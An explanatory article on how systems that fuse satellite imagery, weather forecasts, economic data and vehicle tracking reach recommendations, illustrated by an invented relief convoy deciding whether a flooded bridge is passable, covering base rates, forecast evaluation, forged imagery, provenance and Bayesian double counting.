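# Systems that combine imagery, weather, economic and logistics data to advise on operations: how they reach a judgement, how they fail, and what a human analyst can check

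## From observation to recommended action: what these systems do

Some software systems combine satellite images, weather forecasts, prices and the positions of ships or trucks to estimate what is happening in a place, then recommend what to do about it. Relief agencies, insurers, commodity traders and armed forces have uses for them. Combining observations from several sources into one estimate is called data fusion, and it is decades old. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* that analysis across several sources has traditionally required deep domain knowledge and manual data integration. Their system, a geospatial reasoning agent, is a language model that plans an analysis, calls map, imagery, weather and statistics tools, and writes up the result.

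These systems inform quite different decisions. In disaster response, the charity GiveDirectly uses Google's flood forecasts to choose which communities to pay before a flood reaches them, according to *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025). Assessing damage after a disaster is slower, partly because of the weather. When flash floods hit Kenya in 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and maps, ordered satellite images at once but had none to share until the clouds lifted, according to *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*.

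Food aid decisions follow a slower schedule. Many governments and agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a common scale for how short of food an area is. According to the IPC's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 2.0*, analysts combine wide-ranging evidence to determine how severe the situation is and where. The Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification* gives six months as the common interval between updates. A donor with one shipload of grain can use the classifications to compare districts and decide which gets it.

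A grain trader might count the vessels waiting outside a port, read the harvest forecast and decide whether to buy a cargo today or next week. Governments watch ships too. Whitworth also mentions analysis that led to the interception of a vessel fishing illegally off the Seychelles.

Military users choose and dismiss targets with these systems. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that US Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 such decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds across the whole unit. He also said that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. Whitworth heads the agency that runs the tool, and his figures measure only speed, not how many of the decisions were right. The related Maven Smart System began as an aid to intelligence analysis and is now also used for targeting, logistics and disaster relief,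 according to War Room (2026), an outlet of the US Army War College.

### A convoy and a bridge

In this invented example, a relief agency has ten trucks loaded with 200 tonnes of maize meal at 06:00 on a Tuesday in the rainy season. That is enough to feed 20,000 people for 20 days at half a kilogram per person per day. The town that needs the food is across a river. The direct road is 60 km long and crosses a bridge at kilometre 40. The detour, over a higher bridge upstream, is 240 km. Loaded trucks travel at about 20 km an hour here, so the direct road takes about three hours and the detour about twelve. A convoy that leaves now on the direct road would reach the bridge at about 08:00.

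The agency has four sources:

- A radar flood map. The satellite passed at 18:00 on Monday and the map arrived at 21:00. It marks the bridge and the road on both banks as water.
- A rainfall forecast, which gives a 70 percent chance of more than 40 mm upstream in the next 24 hours.
- Market prices. Maize in the town costs 25 percent more than a week ago.
- Truck positions, from trackers on a commercial haulier's fleet. The last truck crossed the bridge at 16:00 on Monday.

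The system also has a reference database of stored facts about places and objects, which it uses to interpret new observations. The entry for the bridge, from a 2014 survey, gives the deck's height as 3 metres above the river's normal level. The system also has a log, which shows that the bridge was under water on 20 of the 100 earlier mornings with a flood warning for this district. That 20% is the base rate, the share of all cases examined in which the thing one is looking for is present.

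The agency still cannot tell from this whether a loaded truck can cross at 08:00. The flood map will be 14 hours old by then. The maize price is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what one wants to know, here whether goods are reaching the town. It is a loose proxy, since prices also rise when traders hoard or a harvest disappoints. The map's age is also easy to get wrong, because anyone who sees only the 21:00 delivery time will think the map is three hours newer than it is. Provenance protects against this mistake. It is the record of where a piece of data came from, when the observation took place and how the data was processed afterwards.

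### The chain of steps

There are six steps between the satellite and the drivers. The satellite records radar echoes (observation). Software classifies some of those echoes as water at the bridge (detection, the claim that an object or change is present in an observation). The agency's system combines the detected water with rising prices and the absence of trucks, and infers that the road is cut and the town is running short (the picture of the situation). It projects that the river will keep rising through Tuesday (forecast). It advises the agency to send the convoy by the longer route (recommendation). A dispatcher gives the order (action).

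Each step adds something that was not in the one before. Somebody had to choose a rule for which radar echoes count as water. The picture of the situation adds other sources and stored facts, and the forecast adds a model of how rivers behave. A recommendation needs aims and a judgement of how bad a day's delay or a lost truck would be. An order needs somebody with the authority to give it. The advice can therefore be poor even when the radar image is flawless.

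A system that combines sources can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the haulier's office also received the flood map at 21:00 and is holding its trucks this morning because of it. The empty road and the flood map are then largely one piece of evidence. Double counting means treating reports as independent when they share an origin or a cause of error. How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the bridge is under water than if it is not. Whether the resulting percentage should be believed depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, heavy rain falls on seven in ten of the days given a 70 percent chance of it.

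### The JDL levels

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for most of this chain. It comes from a model drawn up in the late 1980s by the data fusion group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Department of Defense committee that oversaw defence research. The early wording was military. White (1991), in *Data Fusion Lexicon*, defined data fusion by its products: refined estimates of position and identity, and timely assessments of "situations and threats". Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), White among them, are frank about the model's authority, writing "We made it up". They prefer to define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be a truck, a flooded road or a famine.

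The model sorts problems into numbered levels according to what one is trying to estimate. Laid against the convoy, they come out like this:

| Step | JDL level | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Input to the model | Radar echoes at 18:00 on Monday |
| Detection | Level 0 (signals and features) and Level 1 (individual objects) | These echoes are water; this bridge is under it |
| Picture of the situation | Level 2 (relationships among things) | Water on the bridge, no trucks crossing, prices up: the town is cut off |
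| Forecast | Level 3 (outcomes and impacts) | The river keeps rising; a convoy on the direct road gets stuck |
| Recommendation | Outside the fusion levels | Send the convoy round |
| Action | Outside the fusion levels | The dispatcher orders the drivers to go |

Level 4 falls outside this sequence because, in the revised model, it covers the system's estimates of its own state, such as whether its sensors are aligned and how accurate its predictions have been. Some versions add a Level 5, "user refinement", for the role of human understanding.

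The definition of Level 3 has changed the most. The committee first called it threat assessment. Under its later name, impact assessment, it also covers courses of action, as Steinberg explains in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*. That brings it close to giving advice. "If the convoy takes the direct road, it will get stuck" is a Level 3 estimate, but "So send it round" is a recommendation. Steinberg and colleagues insist that fusion only estimates the state of the world, while a separate set of functions, which they call resource management, plans and controls. A 2005 variant of the model instead puts planning and control inside its own Levels 4 and 5. The distinction is still worth keeping, because evidence that a system estimates floods well doesn't show that it chooses routes well.

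A system need not work through the levels in numerical order. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* in 2004 that a system can run the levels out of sequence or run one of them alone, and Steinberg and colleagues add that machine learning may infer a situation directly from raw measurements. In the storm example that Efron and Barrington give for Google's agent, the order is nearly reversed. The agent starts from a forecast of hurricane-force winds, finds the populous counties in the path, fetches their boundaries, overlays the wind zones, picks out the most vulnerable postal codes, and only then searches satellite images for critical infrastructure. The chain is best read as a list of what a recommendation rests on, whatever order the software works in.

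### What analysts used to do by hand

People once did all of this work. Llinas and colleagues say the JDL model is useful largely because analysts recognised in it what they were already doing in their heads. Automation has mostly started at the model's lowest levels, where the work was dullest.

Pentagon complaints from 2017 show how dull this work was. Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, then a director of defense intelligence, described analysts who stared at drone video for 6 to 11 hours at a time and did "the same thing photographic interpreters were doing in World War II" (BigDATAwire, 2017). In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), he estimated that such mundane tasks took up 80 percent of their time. Analysts who did spot something typically typed it into a spreadsheet. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts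 to Focus More on the Unknown* that NGA analysts working with satellite imagery may have spent as much as half their time on familiar activities in familiar places. Officials offered these estimates in support of buying software, so the exact percentages should not be relied on, but both suggest that analysts spent much of their time on routine work.

The remedy was Project Maven. In its founding memo, the Department of Defense set out to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video. The first version looked for 38 classes of objects, according to the department, and did very little beyond this detection work (Levels 0 and 1). According to NGA's current description, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven now feeds large volumes of detections into several other platforms and directs analysts to what looks abnormal.

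Automated detection still required manual work, because people had to label the training images. Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, notes that after a category 5 hurricane this could take days or even weeks, too long to help in the emergency. Models already trained on imagery of the whole globe need far fewer labels. They also make it simple to compare two images of the same place and flag a large difference. According to Cazares, a human expert still has to judge what the difference means.

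The upper levels took longer to automate. In 2004 Llinas and colleagues identified them as the hard part because they require reasoning and inference, and language-model agents now attempt them. Some finished products already reach readers without going through an analyst. NGA puts a border on these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the label indicates whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result.

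### Description, interpretation, prescription

Steps of the chain tell us how a system arrived at a sentence. It also helps to ask what would make the sentence wrong.

"The bridge is under water" is a description, which a person at the bridge can check by looking for water over the deck. If there is none, the radar software may have misread wet ground, or the river may have dropped overnight.

"The route is closed" is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even if water does cover the bridge deck. The water may be only 20 cm deep and the deck sound, so that trucks are fording it without trouble. The interpretation can also be right when the deck is dry, because the river has carried off the embankment on the far side or the police have shut the road. Blasch (2015), in *One decade of the Data Fusion Information Group (DFIG) model*, makes the general point that interpretation has to draw on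 context that the data do not contain. Here that context is how deep the water can be before a loaded truck can't cross, what the approaches are like, and who has the power to close a road.

"Send the convoy round" is a prescription, and it can be bad advice even if the route really is closed. If the water will be off the road by noon, waiting six hours and then driving three gets the convoy there sooner than a twelve-hour detour. If armed men robbed trucks on the upstream road last week, the detour may be the worst option. The choice can't be made from a photograph of the bridge, because it depends on what the agency values, what it is prepared to lose and what else it could do with ten trucks.

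Food security analysts separate situation analysis from the later steps that lead to a response. FAO's *IPC Manual Version 1.1* treats it as a distinct stage and remarks that people often overlook it or assume it. Software makes it even easier to overlook, because "bridge flooded, route closed, reroute convoy" fits on one line of a screen, all in the same type. The radar map supports only the claim that there was water at the bridge at 18:00 on Monday. A system that concludes from this alone that the route is closed on Tuesday morning is overreaching, which means that it states or recommends more than its evidence or its authority supports.

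An organisation can also choose the response in advance by setting a trigger, a threshold that releases money or starts an action when an estimate crosses it. The agency might decide that every convoy will take the detour once the estimated chance of water on the bridge passes an agreed figure. People have then already weighed the consequences, and on the day the system supplies only the estimate. Drought insurance that pays out on a rainfall or vegetation reading works the same way.

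Without a trigger, the dispatcher has to use judgement, and a well-known risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A dispatcher who would once have telephoned ahead may stop doing so, whether or not the map shows water. The dispatcher needs an independent check, one that uses information or reasoning the system did not use, such as a call to someone who lives beside the bridge. Opening the same flood map in another program is not an independent check, because the information is the same.

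## Establishing what each source measures, how old it is and whether it can be trusted

At 06:00 on Tuesday, the agency's most recent evidence about the bridge is the radar image, which is twelve hours old. The forecast and the maize price don't concern the bridge. Before anyone combines these sources, someone has to establish what the sensor or the clerk recorded, and when.

### Satellite images

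Optical satellites record reflected sunlight. Their pictures are easy to read but need daylight and a clear sky, and floods tend to come with cloud, which delayed the NGA's images of Kenya. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the strength of the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. Calm water reflects the pulse away from the satellite, so it appears dark, and flood-mapping software searches for dark patches in places that are normally dry.

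Water looks dark in radar images, but so do some other surfaces, which can be mistaken for floods. UN-SPIDER's *Flood Mapping with Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 Imagery and Digital Terrain Models*, from the UN's programme on satellite data for disasters, mentions smooth, dry and snow-covered ground. Radar can also miss floods where buildings or trees hide the water. EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, which documents the European Union's automatic Global Flood Monitoring service, warns that the service may miss floods in urban or vegetated areas for this reason.

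According to EODC, the service therefore publishes its flood map with an exclusion mask that marks where radar can't map water, a likelihood from 0 to 100 percent that each remaining pixel is correct, and flags for conditions that may have spoiled the image. A system that takes in only the flood map loses this information, so a town that radar couldn't map looks the same as dry ground. The easiest mistake to make with radar is to assume that an area with no flood marked is not flooded.

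The European service's pixels are 20 metres across, wider than most road bridges. If the agency's map is similar, the pixel at kilometre 40 blends the bridge deck with the river beneath it, which has water in it all year. A dark pixel there is therefore weak evidence of flooding. The dark pixels over the road on both banks are much stronger evidence because that ground is normally dry, but none of these pixels show how deep the water is.

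Satellite data can be out of date for several reasons. Each of the European Sentinel-1 radar satellites repeats its track only every 12 days, so a flood can rise and recede between passes. The European service then takes up to about five hours to process the data. Companies may also delay the release of images. During the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the satellite operator Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

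### Why most alarms about rare things are false

Suppose a detection model scans images of 10,000 bridges after a storm, and 50 of them have failed. The model flags 90 percent of failed bridges and wrongly flags 15 percent of sound ones. It finds 45 of the 50 failures. It also flags about 1,493 of the 9,950 sound bridges, which makes about 1,538 flags in all. The share of flags that are real is

45 / (45 + 1,492.5) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

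An agency that sends an engineer to every flagged bridge will pay for about 34 trips per failure found. The 90 percent figure is the chance that a failed bridge gets a flag. People who mistake it for the chance that a flagged bridge has failed are surprised by how many trips are needed.

The flag is still useful. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so a flag multiplies the odds of failure by six, from 1:199 to 6:199. An unflagged bridge is also less likely to have failed than the average bridge, since only 5 of about 8,463 unflagged bridges have failed. If the agency has one engineer and a week, it should send her to the flagged bridges first, but it shouldn't close all 1,538 roads because of the flags.

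The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on the base rate of failure where it is used, even when the software is unchanged. If 40 of 200 bridges along a single flooded river have failed, the same model flags 36 failed bridges and 24 sound ones, so 60 percent of its flags are correct.

A vendor's accuracy figure can hide all this. The model in the example classifies 85 percent of the 10,000 bridges correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.5 percent of them. A better measure is the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that the European flood service has to reach at least 70 percent on this index. The JRC's assessment used cases in which there had been a flood. A product that does well on those cases can still produce mostly false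 alarms when run daily over places where floods are rare.

### Weather forecasts

A weather forecast is a calculation rather than a measurement. It starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere based on observations and an earlier forecast. Physics-based models then solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, while machine-learned models are trained on decades of past analyses to predict how one state tends to follow another. Small errors at the start grow, so forecasting centres run a model many times from slightly different starting points and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 35 of 50 runs put more than 40 mm of rain upstream of the bridge, the raw forecast is a 70 percent chance of that much rain.

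Machine-learned weather models are now in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put the single-run version of its AI model, AIFS, into service on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the centre's physics-based system for most variables. However, AIFS uses a 31 km grid, coarser than the physics-based system's 9 km, and tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones.

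Average error is a poor guide to how accurate a forecast will be on the days when a relief agency most needs it, and researchers argued about those days throughout 2026. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counted per grid cell. On ordinary days, most of the AI models they tested were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics run. On record days, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records, and the error grew the further the temperature rose above the old record.

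Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that this compares two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 42 degrees are equally likely, it forecasts 38 and misses the extreme. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 42. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared a physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, using land temperatures for 2022. Of the heat records that occurred, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent for the two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI ensembles still scored better on measures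 designed for extremes.

The disagreement is partly about scoring. Testing only on days when a record fell favours a model that constantly predicts records, because its false alarms aren't counted. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking of single-run models changes with the score. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. One of the scores they used can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which favours models that predict records less often. In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues had tried to account for false alarms by also selecting days on which the model itself forecast a record, and HRES still performed better. There is therefore still some case against single-run AI forecasts of records, but the case against AI ensembles looks weak,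 at least for heat.

None of this is about rain, which is what the convoy needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because the reference data were too poor, and Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature. The results for rain vary by region:

- *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) covers the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to many coasts. AIFS and Google's GraphCast placed the heavy rain better than the American physics-based models did, but produced moderate-to-heavy rain too often.
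- In the Indian monsoon GraphCast errs the other way. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) found its heavy-rain days too light at one, two and three days ahead.
- In Africa AI models did better than ECMWF's physics-based system in wet regions and worse in dry highlands, according to Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. The median gain, after the same statistical correction for every model, was about 5 percent. The AI models' grid of roughly 25 km is too coarse for the storm systems that bring much of the continent's rain.

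AI models can also forecast a tropical cyclone's position well but underestimate its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested Google's FGN on storms from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the physics-based ensemble did in about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score, but the peak winds it forecast were too low. A model with a good global score can also be inaccurate in a particular valley. Gascón (2026), in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, found that AIFS was about 5 °C too warm on winter nights at one valley station because it missed the cold air that pools there, although it beat the physics-based models on mountain tops.

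Even yesterday's rainfall is an estimate in much of Africa, because rain gauges are few and getting fewer. Nath and colleagues list three editions of NASA's satellite rainfall product, which appear after 4 hours, 14 hours and three and a half months. They tested the forecasts against the last and most accurate edition, as researchers usually do, but a dispatcher works from the 4-hour edition.

Forecasts can also agree and still be wrong. The second version of the AIFS ensemble starts from the same initial conditions as the physics-based system, according to ECMWF, so an error in those conditions affects both. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tend to make errors on the same events.

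The forecast gives a 70 percent chance of heavy rain upstream by Wednesday morning. The convoy would reach the bridge in two hours, before most of that rain has fallen, let alone run down the river, so the 70 percent figure is not the chance that the trucks will find the bridge flooded.

### Economic data and proxies

Economic data comes from asking people. Enumerators visit markets, companies fill in forms and customs officers record what importers declare. National accounts typically come out a month or more after the quarter ends. The first figures are estimates from incomplete returns, and statistical offices revise them for years. A system trained on the revised figures will receive the rougher first estimates when it is used.

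Market prices are available sooner but can mislead. If the enumerator visits the convoy's town on Saturdays, the 25 percent rise in the price of maize came before Monday's flood and can't have been caused by it, so the agency needs the date of the visit to interpret the rise. Prices can also hide a shortage. Traders who have sold out have no price to quote, so the average across the stalls that still have maize can look stable even when the shortage is at its worst.

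When the official figure comes too late or doesn't exist, analysts use proxies. Light at night is a popular one for economic activity. The American satellites most often used for this pass at around half past one in the morning and record how bright the ground is. Brightness tracks electric lighting, which tends to grow with income. It also drops in a power cut, and it can appear to drop when a city switches to white LED streetlights, because the sensor barely registers the blue part of their light. Poor farming districts may emit almost no light, whether the harvest is good or bad. Darkness over the convoy's town on Monday night could be caused by a famine, a fallen power line or a shortage of diesel.

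Oil-tank shadows are a neater proxy because the geometry is exact. Many large crude-oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil. As the tank empties the roof sinks, and the wall casts a longer shadow onto it. Let *H* be the height of the wall, *h* the height of the roof and *θ* the angle of the sun above the horizon. The shadow outside the tank has length *H*/tan *θ* and the shadow inside has length (*H* − *h*)/tan *θ*. Dividing one by the other removes the angle of the sun:

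share full = *h*/*H* = 1 − (inner shadow / outer shadow).

A tank whose wall casts a 20-metre shadow on the ground outside and a 5-metre shadow on the floating roof inside is 75 percent full. The method needs a clear sky and doesn't work on tanks with fixed roofs or on underground storage. It also doesn't show who owns the oil. A trader who sees the tanks fill may wrongly conclude from an accurate measurement that demand is weak, when a nearby refinery has merely shut for maintenance.

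### Ship and truck positions

Large ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The position comes from a satellite-navigation receiver. The crew enter the destination by hand, and often mistype it or leave a previous port in place. Stations on shore receive the broadcasts near the coast and satellites receive them at sea, though in crowded waters the messages collide and satellites miss many of them. Truck trackers work similarly but usually report over the mobile network.

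Ship and truck tracking feeds can be only a few seconds old, so people tend to trust them more than they should, but the feeds have gaps. International rules require AIS on most large ships but exempt warships and many small fishing boats. Captains also switch it off to smuggle, to fish where they aren't allowed, or to avoid attack. Truck trackers stop reporting where mobile masts have lost power, which is often where the flood is. Gaps therefore cluster in the places and at the times that matter most, and a system that fills them by assuming normal traffic will be wrong in a consistent direction.

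A gap in the convoy's truck feed may mean little. The feed has recorded no truck crossing the bridge in the fourteen hours since 16:00 on Monday, but most of those hours were dark. If the haulier's drivers don't travel at night, they could have crossed during perhaps two of those hours. The feed also covers only one company's trucks, so local pickups without trackers may have been crossing since dawn.

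### Deliberate deception

Everything so far has been accident. People also falsify data on purpose, and each kind of feed has its own methods.

Jamming, spoofing and false reporting can all put a ship in the wrong place on the map. Jamming drowns the satellites' signals in noise, so receivers lose their position. Spoofing sends out false signals that make receivers calculate the wrong position. In false reporting, the crew broadcasts invented coordinates. Only false reporting is good evidence against the crew, since interference near a war zone affects every ship in the area. In June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the United Arab Emirates during heavy interference around the Strait of Hormuz, but the Emirati authorities blamed a misjudgement aboard one of the ships. A radar image taken at the right moment can settle whether a ship is where it reports itself to be,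 since radar detects the hull and doesn't rely on the broadcast.

Decoys can deceive an analyst even when the sensor works perfectly, because the sensor is accurately recording something real, such as an inflatable tank or a jet painted on a runway. In March 2026, an image spread that appeared to show a US strike on painted jets in Iran. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that somebody had made the image with Google's AI tools, so both the decoys and the strike it showed were fake.

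Forged satellite images became common in that war. The best documented example appeared in the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper close to the Iranian state, as a "before and after" of an American radar destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified the site as a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, and the "after" picture was an AI-made alteration of it. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* mentions one clue, a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures. Iran had in fact attacked the Bahrain base, as DW points out, and genuine satellite images show damage there, so a site may have been hit even when a picture of the damage is forged.

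Fake satellite images have become very easy to make. On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda describes using it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google withdrew the feature the day after its release and promised stronger guardrails.

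Imagery can be forged without AI. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that somebody had hidden on Yandex Maps by covering it with copied squares of forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings. An edit like this is more worrying for an automated system than a viral picture, because the map service's images may end up in the system's reference database, where nobody looks at them again.

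Other deceptions use genuine pictures with false captions. People linked a video of an explosion to the war in Iran, but PolitiFact traced it to a 2015 chemical warehouse accident in China. Software that looks for signs of AI generation would correctly find none in that footage. Such software also raises false alarms. As in the bridge example, when nearly all the images in a feed are genuine, many of those it flags will be genuine too. False accusations of fakery also do harm. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war cast permanent doubt on what others have documented.

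These forgeries were aimed at the public. None of the cases shows a forgery fooling a relief agency's or an army's own software, and Korda doubts that fake images alone are likely to start wars or influence targeting. A fake picture on social media poses little risk to a system that buys images directly from the satellite's operator, but much more to one that gathers "reports from the area" from the web.

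### What a provenance record can and cannot show

A good provenance record includes the time of observation, the name of the sensor and the names of everyone who handled the file. If the operator digitally signs the file, a later user can confirm that nobody has changed it since.

A signature can't prove that data matches what is on the ground. A satellite company can sign an authentic image of a decoy, and a truck tracker can sign a position calculated from spoofed signals. A record of where data came from is also only as reliable as its first entry. The Decoder reports that *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very probably AI-made. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into this supply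 chain without labelling them. Each newsroom could name its supplier, but the problem arose before the earliest source it knew of.

Google's image generators embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, which helped to expose several of the wartime fakes. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* relied on it for an image from April 2026, but also checked that the picture matched no real satellite imagery of American bases in Kuwait. Finding the mark is strong evidence that Google's AI made or altered at least part of a picture, but its absence proves almost nothing, because other generators and ordinary editing software don't add it. After the launch in Google Earth, Google assured critics that anyone unsure about an image could check it for the mark, but researchers quickly showed otherwise, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

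The strongest check is usually a second observation from somebody else. The Straits Times reports that when pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger appeared online, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that they were fake. This check only works if the second observation is recent. An authentic, complete record can still describe a place as it was years ago, as the outdated target record at Minab in Iran did. The convoy's bridge survey is twelve years old, and riverbeds shift, so 3 metres above the normal level in 2014 may be 2 metres now.

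### An intake checklist

| Feed | Find out before using it | For the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Time of the pass; pixel size; where the sensor can't detect the target; who supplied the file | Passed at 18:00 on Monday. Give more weight to the flooded banks than to the pixel at the bridge |
| Weather | Time of issue; area and hours covered; single run or ensemble; past performance on this hazard in this region | Covers rain upstream for 24 hours, not the river at 08:00 |
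| Economic data | Date of collection; first or revised figure; what else could move it | Ask which day the enumerator went to the market |
| Ship and truck positions | Time of the last report; normal traffic at that hour; who carries no tracker; any jamming nearby | Last crossing at 16:00 on Monday. Ask whether the drivers work at night |
| Reference database | Date of the last survey; what may have changed since | Surveyed in 2014. Ask the roads department about repairs and the riverbed |

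## Combining the sources into one estimate

The agency now has four dated reports, none of which describes the bridge at 08:00 on Tuesday. To turn them into one estimate, a system has to place them on a common map and timeline, work out which ones concern the same object, decide how much weight to give each, and combine them. From the same four reports, it can estimate a 40, 73 or 94 percent chance that the trucks can't cross, depending on which reports are independent of one another.

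### One map, one clock and one question

Files about the same place rarely line up. A satellite image may be a few dozen metres out of line with the road map laid over it, which is enough to make a river appear on top of a road. Times may not match either. Satellite operators generally use Coordinated Universal Time, which is three hours behind local time in East Africa, so software that reads an image's timestamp as local time there will treat the image as three hours older than it is.

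Sources also differ in how much ground one value covers. A flood map may have 20-metre pixels and a rainfall forecast 25-kilometre cells. To overlay them, software usually copies a cell's forecast value into all of the roughly 1.6 million flood-map pixels it covers. The rainfall layer then looks as detailed as the flood map, but two sides of a valley will probably show the same rainfall because they lie in the same forecast cell.

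The reports must also address the same question, which here is whether a loaded truck can cross the bridge. The 20 percent base rate from the agency's log is the share of all mornings with any water on the bridge. Suppose the water was shallow on half of those mornings and loaded trucks drove through it. The bridge would then have been impassable on only 10 of the 100 mornings in the log, so the right base rate for the convoy would be 10 percent.

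### Which reports concern the same object

Suppose a radar image shows one ship's hull, and two ships have broadcast positions 700 and 900 metres away from it. If the typical position error is a kilometre and the hull belongs to one of the two, there is only about a 54% chance that it belongs to the nearer ship. The simplest matching method, nearest neighbour, assigns the hull to the nearer ship and ignores the uncertainty. The other ship then has a broadcast position but no matching hull, which looks like false reporting, and a coastguard may send a patrol boat after a ship that reported its position honestly.

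Julier, Uhlmann and Nicholson call nearest-neighbour matching "notoriously unreliable" in *A Method for Dealing with Assignment Ambiguity*. A more careful method keeps every possible matching until later evidence rules some out. However, ten either-or cases make 1,024 combinations, and Julier and colleagues point out that the method runs in real time only when there are few. They propose using covariance union, which replaces the competing versions with a single estimate whose stated uncertainty is wide enough to cover them all.

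### The odds for the bridge

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 10 percent chance that the bridge is impassable equals odds of 1 to 9. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The agency's ratios are 6 for the radar flood map, 3 for the rainfall forecast, 4 for the absence of trucks and 2 for the price rise.

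Ratios like these come from past cases. For example, if prices jumped before 6 of the 10 impassable mornings (60 percent) and 27 of the 90 others (30 percent), the ratio is 2. Because the sample has only 10 impassable mornings, a jump before one more of them would raise the ratio to 2.3, and one fewer would lower it to 1.7. People who can't find past cases have to guess the ratios, so the accuracy of the result depends on their guesses.

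| What is true of the reports | Combined ratio | Odds | Chance the bridge is impassable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are independent | 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The flood map already used the forecast, and the price rise reflects news of the missing trucks | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| As above, and the trucks are silent because a phone mast failed | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

The first row shows the result when a system multiplies everything it receives. Multiplying is correct only if the reports are independent once we know the state of the bridge. Agreement between reports is a problem only when they would have agreed whether or not the bridge was flooded.

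In the second row they would. Some mapping software is more likely to classify a dark pixel as water when heavy rain is expected. If the agency's flood map came from such software, its ratio of 6 already includes the forecast, and multiplying by 3 counts the forecast twice. If the market traders raised their prices because they heard that no trucks were coming, the price rise adds nothing to the truck data. If both are true, only the radar and truck data should be counted, and the chance falls from 94 to 73 percent.

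The third row also leaves out the truck data, because without a mast no tracker signals arrive whether or not trucks are crossing. The odds are the same if the haulier held its trucks because of the flood map. Only the radar evidence is left, and the bridge is now more likely to be passable than not.

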